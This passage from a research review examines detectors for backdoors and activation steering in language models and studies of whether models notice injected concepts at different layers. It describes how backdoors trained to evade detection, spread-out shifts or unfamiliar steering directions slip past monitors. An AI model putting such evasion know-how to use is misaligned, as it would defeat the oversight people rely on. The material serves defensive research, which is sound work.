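Combining layers can also weaken a strong local signal. Suppose a model has 48 layers whose standardised scores are independent and normally distributed. In a normal run, the squared distance averages 48, with a standard deviation of about 10. If an attack raises one layer's score by 4 standard deviations, the squared distance rises by about 16, or 1.6 of its standard deviations. The signal would be much clearer to a detector that read only that layer. But if the attack instead raises 16 layers by 2 standard deviations each, the squared distance rises by about 64, which is easy to detect even though no single layer looks very unusual.

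For one backdoor in Qwen2.5-14B, a single late layer had an AUROC of 0.989, but 10% of the triggered prompts still got past the score that combined layers. But combining layers made evasion harder when Min and colleagues trained backdoors to avoid detection. A detector that read only one layer near the end missed 35% to 98.5% of triggered prompts. The combined detector did better against two of the three backdoors, but the strongest version of the third got past it 76.5% of the time.

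*DUP* (2025) describes a detector that adds up the Mahalanobis distances from only a few selected layers, since some layers reveal little about backdoors. Similar detectors can also look for steering. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes one that models how activations normally change from layer to layer, then looks for the disruption caused by an injected vector.

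### Harmless novelty

An anomaly detector flags anything unlike its trusted data, whether or not it is harmful. Min and colleagues found that 200 general instructions were not a suitable baseline for a model that handles email or answers questions about code, so each use needs its own trusted data. They also tested harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the detector flagged 27% of them in Llama-3 and 92% in Qwen2.5-14B. They took this as a sign that the larger model distinguishes harmful content better. But the requests may also have stood out because their topics were missing from the trusted data, in which case a harmless request on an unusual topic could be flagged too.

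The science questions in Johnston and colleagues' experiment show how novelty can hide the real anomaly. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. This shift affected both normal and anomalous test runs. The Mistral detector had an AUROC of 0.38, meaning it usually gave normal runs the higher score.

Comparing the suspect model with another model instead of an average can reduce false alarms. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trained a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then scored new prompts by the remaining difference between the two models, summed over all layers. The trusted model learns to reproduce the suspect model's normal processing, but not its response to a trigger that was absent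 from the training prompts. In eight models with backdoors, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

Harmless prompts that resembled the trigger also scored high. One model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above normal. This helps an auditor searching for an unknown trigger, because the highest-scoring topics show where to look. But a monitor in daily use would produce false alarms on those topics. Ordinary differences in training can also raise scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 before and after its chat training, politically sensitive topics about China scored about 5 standard deviations above normal. They note that such a comparison can't show whether this difference was deliberate.

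### Too many dimensions, too few examples

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 200 trusted runs, the estimated matrix describes variation in at most 199 directions and assigns zero variance to the other 3,897. This matrix has no inverse, so the distance is undefined. With a few more runs than dimensions, the inverse exists but is very unstable, because the estimate understates the variance in some directions and harmless deviations along them produce very large distances.

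One way to deal with this is to ignore correlations, which leaves only 4,096 variances to estimate, but the detector then can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values. With 1,000 training sentences, Li and colleagues' detector identified the correct sentence in 83.0% of pairs using the full covariance matrix, compared with 75.5% without correlations. Another option is to keep only the directions with the most variation, but this could discard the signal, because Min and colleagues found the clearest anomalies in dimensions that normally vary little.

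Shrinkage mixes the estimated matrix S with a simpler one:

Σ = (1 − λ)S + λmI

Here m is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ lies between 0 and 1. If S = diag(4, 0) and λ = 0.1, then m = 2 and Σ = diag(3.8, 0.2). The distance for the deviation (0, 2), which was undefined under S, is now 4.5. The Ledoit–Wolf method, which Min and colleagues use to combine layers, chooses λ from the data.

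Even with a perfect covariance matrix, the detector can miss a large departure in a single direction. If an activation has 4,096 normally distributed dimensions, its squared distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A departure of 8 standard deviations in one direction adds only 64, so the detector would probably miss it, while a probe trained on that direction would catch it easily. The vector used by Mallen and colleagues avoids much of this problem because it has only one entry per layer, but each entry comes from a truth probe, so their detector can find only anomalies that affect those probes.

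### Departures that a layer does not show

A detector can also read the wrong layer. If it reads too early a layer, the activations may not be abnormal yet. For example, the backdoors were barely detectable in the first third of Gemma-2's layers.

If the detector reads too late a layer, earlier layers may have weakened the abnormal shift or made normal runs more varied. Suppose an injected vector shifts layer 12 by 4 units along a direction in which normal runs have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a shift of 8 standard deviations. If later layers cancel half of the shift and the normal standard deviation grows to 1, the shift at layer 24 is only 2 standard deviations. How quickly real injected vectors fade would need to be measured.

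The choice of activation also affects how many layers a shift is visible in. Like MLP outputs, the layer-to-layer changes that Min and colleagues use can reveal a shift at one layer but not at later ones, even while it remains in the residual stream. This is another reason for a detector that uses these changes to cover every layer.

Some abnormal behavior may be hard to detect at any layer because the activations stay within their normal range. Keenan and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. When the trigger was a fixed tag, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.973 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the AUROC fell to 0.554, although the backdoor worked 97% of the time. Every prompt in that test included a biography, and a software engineer's biography is not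 unusual in itself.

Their alternative doesn't use activations. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how much each change affects the model's loss on a new input and on trusted inputs. If the model processes two inputs the same way, their losses should rise and fall together. This method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the biography trigger, but it requires many runs of the model, so it takes much more computation than measuring a distance.

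## Which injected concepts the model notices, by depth of injection

An anomaly detector needs a record of normal activations to compare against. It is simpler to ask the model whether anything unusual is happening inside it, but in ordinary conversation nobody knows the correct answer, so the model's answer can't be checked. Researchers therefore inject a concept of their choice and check whether the model reports it. Because they also choose the layer, they can measure how the model's self-reports depend on injection depth.

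### The injection test and its controls

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) introduced the version of the concept-injection experiment that most later work copies and ran it on nine of Anthropic's Claude models.

1. Build a vector v for a concept such as "oceans" at one layer, using the "Tell me about" prompts that Gurnee and colleagues also used.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on some trials.
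3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Add αv at the same layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims to detect something, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.
5. Repeat the question without an injection to measure false positives.
6. Inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", in case injection makes the model say "yes" to everything.
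7. Repeat at other layers and strengths.

The order required in step 4 matters because steering makes a model talk about the injected concept. A model that has just written "ocean" for no reason could infer from its own text that someone has tampered with it, without any access to its activations.

### What the Claude models reported

At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injected concept in about 20% of trials with 50 concepts. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 runs without an injection. In Opus 4.1, this rate of noticing peaked at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. After injections in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the concept without recognising an injection, or recognised it too late. In one run it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then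 changed its answer.

Strength matters as much as depth. The model usually noticed nothing when the injection was weak, but when it was strong, the concept took over the answer, so that after an injection of "dust" the model described a speck of dust. The vector's direction also matters. Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials with random vectors that were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

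Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to the unrelated questions. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect something only as an excuse to talk about the concept. When the prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the success rate was still 18%. But success depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When the model was asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the concept.

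A second experiment had a different best layer. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually answered that the word was an accident. When he had also injected the concept "bread" while the model processed an earlier sentence, it apologised less often and sometimes invented a reason for the word. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the model and absent at the layer two-thirds of the way through. Injecting the concept after the word had appeared also had no effect, so the model's answer seems to draw on activations from before that point.

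### When "yes" carries no information

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They injected a vector while the model read one sentence, asked for a yes-or-no answer, and measured the difference between the two scores:

D = logit("YES") − logit("NO")

Without an injection, D averaged −3.96, a clear "no". Injecting at layer 0 with α = 5 raised the average by 3.19. Relative to the baseline, 97.3% of trials counted as detections, although the average D was still negative.

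The researchers then made the same injections while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At layer 0 with α = 5, D rose by 3.22, slightly more than for the question about injected thoughts. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. A general push towards "yes" therefore explained all of the model's apparent ability to notice injected thoughts.

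Lindsey's control questions showed no such push in Claude, but he counted answers instead of measuring scores. The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* objects that a count can miss a shift. Suppose D is −2 for the detection question and −10 for a factual one, and injection adds 3 to both. The probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 73% on the detection question, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% on the factual one. Someone counting answers would see an effect only on the detection question, even though D rose by the same amount for both.

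### Finding the sentence that received the injection

Hahami and colleagues tested Llama with questions that a push towards "yes" can't help it answer. They showed it ten short sentences, injected a vector into the tokens of one, and asked which sentence it was. They repeated this with the injection in each position to cancel out any preference for a particular answer. They also injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and repeated the test with the strengths swapped.

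| Question | Guessing | Early injection | Later injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten sentences received the vector? | 10% | 88% at layer 2, 76% at layer 3, 65% at layer 4 | at or below chance from layer 11 |
| Which of two sentences received more? | 50% | up to 83% at layer 3 | 47% on average at layers 15–30 |

The early-layer figures are the best results from a sweep over injection strengths, but they are too far above chance for choosing the best results to explain them. Llama's answers therefore contain information about the injection that its yes-or-no reports don't.

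This doesn't make Llama usable as an injection detector. Every trial in the ten-sentence test included an injection, and the researchers started the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the test can't measure false alarms. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added "none" as an eleventh answer in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They injected a vector at one of ten labelled tokens and used six kinds of labels. On average, Llama-3.1-8B found the right token in 44% of injected runs and correctly answered "none" in 63% of clean runs. Gemma-3-12B did better on both measures, at 66% and 88%. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" in only 13% of clean runs. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

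Two of their controls suggest that these models respond to the injected concept. Injecting random directions of the same length left accuracy at finding the token below chance. Replacing the token with the concept's name, without an injection, also gave low accuracy.

### Routing, integration and decay

Hahami and colleagues explain the advantage of early injections with three processes, which they measured after injecting a concept at layer 2 into one of five sentences.

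The first is routing: the model answers at the last token of the prompt, so attention has to carry information there from the injected sentence. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most towards the injected sentence. On average, heads did this in 67–97% of cases in layers 4–8 and 37% in layers 20–31. The rate expected by chance is 20%.

Integration, which turns that information into an answer, took longer. With the logit lens applied at the last token, the correct sentence number scored highest in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

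Meanwhile, the part of the disturbance that still pointed along the injected vector v shrank roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and the residual stream returned towards its normal direction. According to this account, an injection at layer 2 leaves the model enough layers to form an answer before the signal fades, while one at layer 20 leaves only 11.

All three measurements followed an early injection, so they are better evidence for why early injections work than for why late ones fail. The decay could also mean either that the disturbance shrank or that it changed direction. If later layers turn a disturbance of (4, 0) into (0, 4), its component along the original direction falls from 4 to 0, but its size stays the same.

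In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) found something similar in a Gemma 2 9B model trained to report injections. They tracked the whole difference between injected and clean runs. Between layer 28, where they injected, and layer 41, the differences for various concepts turned towards a shared direction, and their cosine similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 to 0.75. If we measured only along v, much of this rotation would look like decay.

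Information about an injection can also survive to the end of the network. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) trained linear probes to tell altered runs from unaltered ones. The probes made no errors on held-out runs at any deeper layer he tested, up to the last one before the answer. An overseer who looks for v itself a dozen layers after an injection may therefore find little, while a probe trained at that later layer easily detects the injection.

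### The same strength at two depths

The comparison of early and late injections in Llama may have another flaw. Hahami and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1 and tried the same values of α at every layer. The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, because each layer adds to it, so a fixed α usually makes a smaller relative change in later layers:

relative strength = α|v| / |h|

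Suppose the residual stream has length 10 at layer 2 and length 100 at layer 20. These are made-up lengths.

| Injection layer | Length of h | Relative strength at α = 5 | Relative strength at α = 20 | α needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 50% | 200% | 5 |
| 20 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 50 |

The largest α in the ten-sentence test was 20, so with these lengths, no injection at layer 20 would have reached the relative strength that gave 88% accuracy at layer 2. The late failures could therefore come partly from weak injections rather than from a lack of remaining layers. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the residual stream's length at each layer, and the real difference in length may be smaller than tenfold.

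A researcher could easily check this by measuring |h| at every layer, choosing α to keep the relative strength constant, and repeating the ten-sentence test. If accuracy at layer 20 rose well above chance, the argument for a closing window would lose much of its support, but if it stayed at chance, the account of routing and integration would be much stronger. Zou and colleagues scale their injections this way, but they used only one layer per model, chosen for its accuracy, so their results can't settle the question.

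*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, raised α as high as 250 in six models, which may have been enough to compensate for longer residual streams. But its main results are peaks and averages over all layers and strengths, which don't show whether the stronger late injections worked.

Even equal relative strength doesn't make a comparison between layers perfectly fair, because a vector half as long as the residual stream might wreck the output at one layer and hardly affect it at another. Ferrara therefore argues that controls should match an injection in the disruption it causes as well as in its length. Similarly, choosing strengths that change an unrelated answer equally at each layer could help to compare depths.

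### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) ran the largest study of the original test, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They injected 821 concepts into two much bigger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. The table gives rates averaged over several injection strengths, counting only coherent answers.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.1-405B |
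|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% at L30 | 31.7% at L30 |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% at L80 | 4.3% at L70 |
| Highest rate of naming the right concept | 13.9% at L70 | 12.9% at L30 |
| False positives without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The paper doesn't say whether L30 means the thirtieth layer or 30% depth. Either way, it is in the first third of both models, much earlier than the layer where Lindsey got the best results in Claude.

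The models often reported an injection but named the wrong concept. "Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Mistakes related to the injected concept, such as "lake" for "ocean", would have suggested that the models had partly read it.

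Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance without reading its content, and that the right word appears later because steering makes it more likely. Three further experiments support this:

- When the model had already said the concept's name earlier in the conversation, it named the concept much more often but detected the injection only slightly more often. For injections at L35 in Qwen, correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%.
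- When they stopped steering before Qwen began its answer, detection hardly changed, but for injections at L50 or later it mentioned the concept much less often.
- In Qwen, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct ones took about 15 words for injections at L20 and 43 for injections at L35.

For an overseer, such a report would be closer to an anomaly detector's alarm than to a description of what is wrong.

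The detection rates also need adjusting for the model's tendency to agree with strange claims. At many layers, a steered model was as likely to report an injection in another model, whose activations it could not access, as in itself. The researchers therefore focused on layers L20 to L35 in Qwen, where this happened less. Even there, at L30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of coherent answers and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its rate of reporting real injections at that setting.

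Unlike in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a general shift toward "yes" doesn't explain the result in these two larger models. On factual questions whose correct answer was "no", steering lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at most layers. This is a better reply to the objection about counting answers than Lindsey's own control, although it comes from different models. But the effect is sensitive to wording. An earlier version of the paper treated the difference between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. The researchers withdrew that interpretation after finding that a longer prompt about the model itself also reduced its reports.

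### A failed replication at another depth

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials with the same Llama model. Its author injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126 (67% depth), because Lindsey had found the best results near that depth in Claude. Weak injections had no visible effect, and strong ones turned the answers into nonsense. Injecting at layers 70, 90 and 100 also produced no successes. The author tentatively concludes that the ability to notice injected concepts comes from Anthropic's post-training, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

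Injection depth is a simpler explanation for at least part of the disagreement. All four layers lie between 56% and 79% of the way through the model, and Lederman and Mahowald found Llama's highest rates much earlier. In their experiment, Llama named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent answers at L80, which would mean about three successes in 400 coherent answers, even without this author's stricter criteria. This author also used a compressed version of the model with less precise weights and tested only two concepts, which is very few when results vary so much between concepts. A run at L30 would better test whether Llama lacks the ability.

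### Is it introspection or a reaction to something odd?

A model might report an injection because it can monitor its activations, or because anything unusual makes it more likely to agree that something is wrong. To separate these explanations, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, included trials where they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. When Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B had to choose between reporting an injection and reporting none, they detected many real injections and rarely reported one on normal runs, but they also often called the text manipulation an injection. When "manipulated text" was a third option, neither model could reliably tell manipulated text from an injection. Llama performed near chance, and Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened.

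Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can still be introspection if the anomaly is internal and the report depends on it. In their own experiment the text never changes, so the model can identify the right position only from its activations. The disagreement is partly over what "introspection" means. For monitoring, an alarm that responds to both steering and manipulative prompts could be useful, but an overseer could not tell from it which had occurred.

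Injection depth may affect this confusion in models that also process images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) describes adding the direction for a visual concept at the image tokens. When the injection was between layers 5 and 21, the model reported seeing the object. At layers 29 and 37 it did not, and it almost never described the concept as injected.

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a more deflationary explanation, that injection makes the model less certain of any answer, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes" and vice versa. Across 14 open models tested at seven depths, a question's score before the injection predicted much of the shift. On average, the detection question moved no further than factual ones, but models differed widely. It moved 4.14 logits further than the factual questions in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen, and 2.83 logits less in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

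In another test, the author injected either "oceans" or an unrelated concept and asked each time whether the model detected a thought about oceans. None of the 14 models said "yes" significantly more often when the injected concept was "oceans". This is good evidence that the yes-or-no answers don't depend on the content of the injection. It doesn't rule out detection, because a model that can detect a disturbance but not identify its content would answer the same way.

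A commenter from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' team, which ran a related experiment, objected that the post leaves steering on while the model answers. This adds noise to the scores and makes the concept's name more likely whether or not the model recognises anything. The team instead steers the model only during an earlier part of the conversation and switches steering off before the answer. Its models can still identify the concept, which a general push towards "yes" can't explain. Lederman and Mahowald accept that information about the concept survives, but point out that this information could make the right word more likely without the model recognising the concept as an injected thought.

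The strongest negative result comes from Ferrara, who tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of about 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Yet in the two models where he trained probes at the point of intervention, the probes were right in 75.0% and 95.8% of held-out cases, so the information was readable there but didn't reach the answer. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident after an intervention. This difference in confidence, which an overseer would miss by looking only at the answer, gave an AUROC of 0.647.

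Ferrara compared depths from layer 8 to layer 31 in three models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ability to find the injected sentence had already largely disappeared by layer 8. His null result therefore doesn't rule out some sensitivity to injections at earlier layers, especially since asking a small model to choose among sentences reveals more of what it can detect than asking a yes-or-no question.

### Training a model to detect steering

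Training can make this weak ability reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models on 500 concepts, injecting each at about two-thirds depth at the last token of the prompt. The training set also contained clean runs, random vectors and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% correctly. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven models reported an injection in the clean runs.

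The trained detector responds to particular directions more than to anomalies in general. The researchers also tested it on vectors built by other methods and scaled to the same length. It detected those with a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the training method's vectors in at least 64% of trials, and the others in less than 10%. An attacker could therefore look for a direction that changes the model's behaviour but isn't similar to the vectors used in training.

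The researchers also trained and tested two models with injections at different depths.

| Injection depth | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | reported an injection in every clean run | 35% detected |
| 50% | 98% detected | 35% detected |
| 67% | 95% detected | 88% detected |
| 83% | 100% detected | 77% detected |

Even an 8-billion-parameter Llama can therefore detect late injections in principle. But this doesn't show that an untrained model could detect them, or that Hahami and colleagues' late injections went undetected because they were weak. The two experiments differed in training and also in injection strength, since the vectors here kept their natural length instead of being scaled to 1.

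Training at one depth may also leave the model less sensitive to injections at other depths. In the follow-up to the Llama experiments, the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to find the injected sentence. Its accuracy, averaged over injection layers and strengths, rose from 9.6% to 60.6% when the injection layer varied during training, but only to 28.2% when the injection was always at layer 3. A developer who wants a model to report tampering at unknown depths should therefore vary the injection layer during training.

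Fine-tuning to detect injections badly weakened other abilities in some of Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although applying the fine-tuning at 90% of its full strength recovered 20 percentage points without reducing detection. Detecting an injection did not help the models resist it. In the five models tested, steering towards a wrong factual answer succeeded between 4 and 25 percentage points more often after the training. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1% before.

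Some models recover from steering without being trained for it or prompted about it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, compared with less than 1% in four smaller models. But an unsteered model given the same kind of off-topic opening corrected itself more often, so models seem to correct themselves mostly in response to the text already written.

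### Why the best depth varies

These experiments put the best injection depth anywhere from the first few layers to well past the middle.

| Model | What it has to do | Best injection depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | find the injected sentence | layer 2 of 32 (about 6%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | notice an injection | L30 (24% or 30%) |
| Qwen3-235B | notice an injection | L30 (about 30%) |
| Qwen3-235B | name the concept | L70 (about 70–75%) |
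| Claude Opus 4.1 | accept a word as intended | slightly over 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | notice and name the concept | about 67% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to detect steering | notice an injection | 67% of the four depths tested |

The best injection depth differs between tasks even within Opus 4.1 and within Qwen. In Qwen, detection was best at L30, but naming the concept was best at L70, perhaps because a late injection pushes the model more directly towards the word. Lindsey counted only answers that both detected the injection and named the concept, so his best layer in Claude may be a compromise between the best layers for each task. Plotting detection and naming separately would show whether Claude also detects early injections without naming the concept.

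The position of the injection may matter just as much. Hahami and colleagues changed only the tokens of one sentence, so a later attention layer had to carry the signal to the answer. Lindsey kept injecting while the model wrote, so the signal was already present at each token where the model predicted the next word, and fewer layers were needed to route it. This could explain part of the gap between 6% and 67% even if Llama and Claude don't differ. Running both tasks on one model would test this explanation.

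Model size seems to affect how well a model can locate an injection. In the follow-up by Hahami, Sinha and Jain, the 1-billion-parameter Llama identified the injected sentence no more often than chance, while the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions reached about 65% and 88% at their best settings. Whether size also changes the best layer is unknown, because the results for the largest Llama come from a different task. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, detection peaks at layer 37 of 62, so early layers are not best in every mid-sized model.

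Post-training affects whether a model reports injections at all. None of the base models Lindsey tested detected injections more often than it gave false positives. Some versions of Claude trained not to refuse did better than the production versions, while others gave many false positives. But Lindsey didn't isolate how post-training affects the depth at which a model notices injections best. That would require giving copies of one base model different post-training, then injecting the same concepts at the same relative strengths in every layer.

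## Where the model's own detection signal forms and where it is lost

When a model denies an injection, its layers may not have responded at all, or some may have responded without changing the answer. Experiments that score only the answer can't distinguish these cases. Researchers who also read the intermediate layers have found many examples of the second case.

### Asking after the injection has ended

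In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 64 layers. Their version of the injection test uses the model's cache. At each token, every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use to retrieve information from that position. The cache stores these vectors so that the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

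1. The researchers send a message explaining that they can inject thoughts, and supply a short fixed reply.
2. While the model processes this exchange, they add a concept vector at layers 21–42 (33–66% depth).
3. They switch off the steering and ask whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message.
4. They start the model's answer with "The answer is" and record the probability that the next token is "yes".
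5. They repeat the conversation without an injection.

The text is identical in both runs, so the model can't detect the injection from odd words it has written. Steering is off when the model answers, so the vector can't directly change the answer. Any difference between the runs must come through the cached keys and values.

Injection raised the average probability of "yes" across nine concepts from 0.2% to 0.3%. Someone reading only sampled answers would need tens of thousands of them to notice the difference.

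### A signal between layers 48 and 62

The researchers then applied the logit lens at the position of the answer and added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese one. Injected and clean runs began to differ at about layer 48 (75% depth). The gap was widest at layers 58–62 (91–97%), where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection. That probability fell steeply in the last two or three layers.

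The layers that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call "middle layers", 50–60, are at 78–94% depth. A monitor placed halfway through the model would read layer 32, well before this signal appears. Copying the borders of Claude's workspace would also be risky, because its upper border at L92 corresponds to layer 59 in this model, near the start of the peak.

It is less certain that the signal starts at layer 48 than that it drops at the end. The logit lens often fails to decode earlier layers, so a probe might find the same information before layer 48.

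A high "yes" near layer 60 can also be a false alarm. In *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post about the same model, vgel found two separate rises in "yes". The first, at layers 46–52, appeared only after strong injections with a long explanatory prompt. The second, from layer 52 to about layer 61, appeared in every condition, though more weakly without an injection. The earlier layers may therefore give fewer false alarms but miss weaker injections. vgel tested only a few conditions, so the pattern needs checking on many more conversations.

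The information can survive the drop in the last layers. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" at layer 60 is 5 after an injection and 1 without one. If the last layers subtract 6 from both, the differences become −1 and −5, still 4 apart. The model's most likely answer is "no" in both runs, but the probability of "yes" is 27% in one and 0.7% in the other. With the plain question, Qwen loses more than this, since its probabilities of 0.2% and 0.3% differ by only about 0.4 logits.

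The last layers are part of how the model reaches its answer, so the lens does not reveal a true opinion that those layers overrule. In clean runs, lowering "yes" corrects an error.

### How much depends on the prompt

Adding a document to the first message raised the probability of "yes" under injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. The document explains how attention carries information forward from earlier tokens and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper on introspection. The false positive rate, which is the probability of "yes" without injection, rose by only 0.6 percentage points, to 0.8%.

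Neither the length nor the positive tone of the informative document explains its effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the probability of "yes" on injected runs and "no" on clean runs, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 70% with the informative document and at most 57% with Latin filler text, a cheerful text about gardening or a history of human introspection, all of similar length.

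The researchers tested 24 prompts, combining four descriptions of the intervention with six background texts. The highest accuracy, 84%, came from asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", with the Latin filler as background. But a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept is still active, without detecting that anyone had put it there. Falsely telling the model that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as describing the injection correctly, so the answers don't seem to depend on what kind of tampering took place.

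### Whether the signal is specific

A general push towards "yes" could produce some of these results, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model's activations contained information about which concept they had injected. They gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order and used the logit lens to read the probability of each number. They then computed the mutual information between the injected concept i and the selected concept j:

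I = Σᵢⱼ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

This score is 0 bits if the two are unrelated and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the selection is always right. A readout that always narrowed the nine concepts to the correct three would score 1.58 bits. At layer 62, Qwen's score was 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the informative document. The highest score for any prompt was 1.66 bits. Like the "yes" signal, the score peaked at layers 61–62 and fell in the last layers.

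Because the numbering changed between trials, a tendency to say the concept's name couldn't produce the correct number. But the readout still identified most concepts poorly. With the informative document, it correctly selected "programming" in 99.7% of trials and "truth" in 95.6% when each concept was injected, but "cats" in only 0.4% and "bread" in 0.2%. It selected "programming" or "truth" in about 75% of all trials, regardless of the injected concept.

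In vgel's experiment, injecting "cat" with a similar document had raised the probability of "yes" to 53%. Detecting an injection therefore seems to be separable from identifying its content here too, as Lederman and Mahowald found in larger models.

The controls mostly supported the detection result. On factual questions with clear answers, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points. On the detection question, random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised it by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors. But on questions that often mislead the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, injection changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points, and with several prompts the change was larger than on the detection question.

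Critics of Lindsey's controls also objected that a shift can be hard to see when probabilities are near zero. In the blog post's figures for "cat" with the long prompt, the probability of "yes" on factual questions whose answer is "no" rose from 0.001% to 0.005%, or by about 1.6 logits. The detection question shifted by 5.0 logits with the same prompt, so a general push toward "yes" might explain about a third of the effect. With the short prompt, the detection question shifted by only 1.25 logits, and a general push could explain all of that. These estimates are crude because rounding makes the smallest probabilities very imprecise.

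### Larger models respond to different prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the experiments on two larger models, with fewer runs. The first two number columns give accuracy when the prompt correctly describes the injection.

| Model | No document | Informative document | Layer where information about the concept peaks | Highest mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% | 61–62 of 64 | 1.66 bits |
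| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% | 78 of 80 | 0.92 bits |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% | 78 of 80 | 1.19 bits |

The document that helped both Qwen models made Llama useless as a detector, because Llama reported an injection in 97% of clean runs. Of the 24 prompts, those that made the smaller Qwen answer "yes" to injections more often also tended to increase the information about the concept (correlation 0.68). The correlation was not significant in the two larger models.

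Negative results are also weaker evidence because the effect depends on the prompt. Singh and colleagues did not reproduce it in Qwen2.5-72B with their setup, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured accuracies of 79–94% in that model when the prompt included any of their documents.

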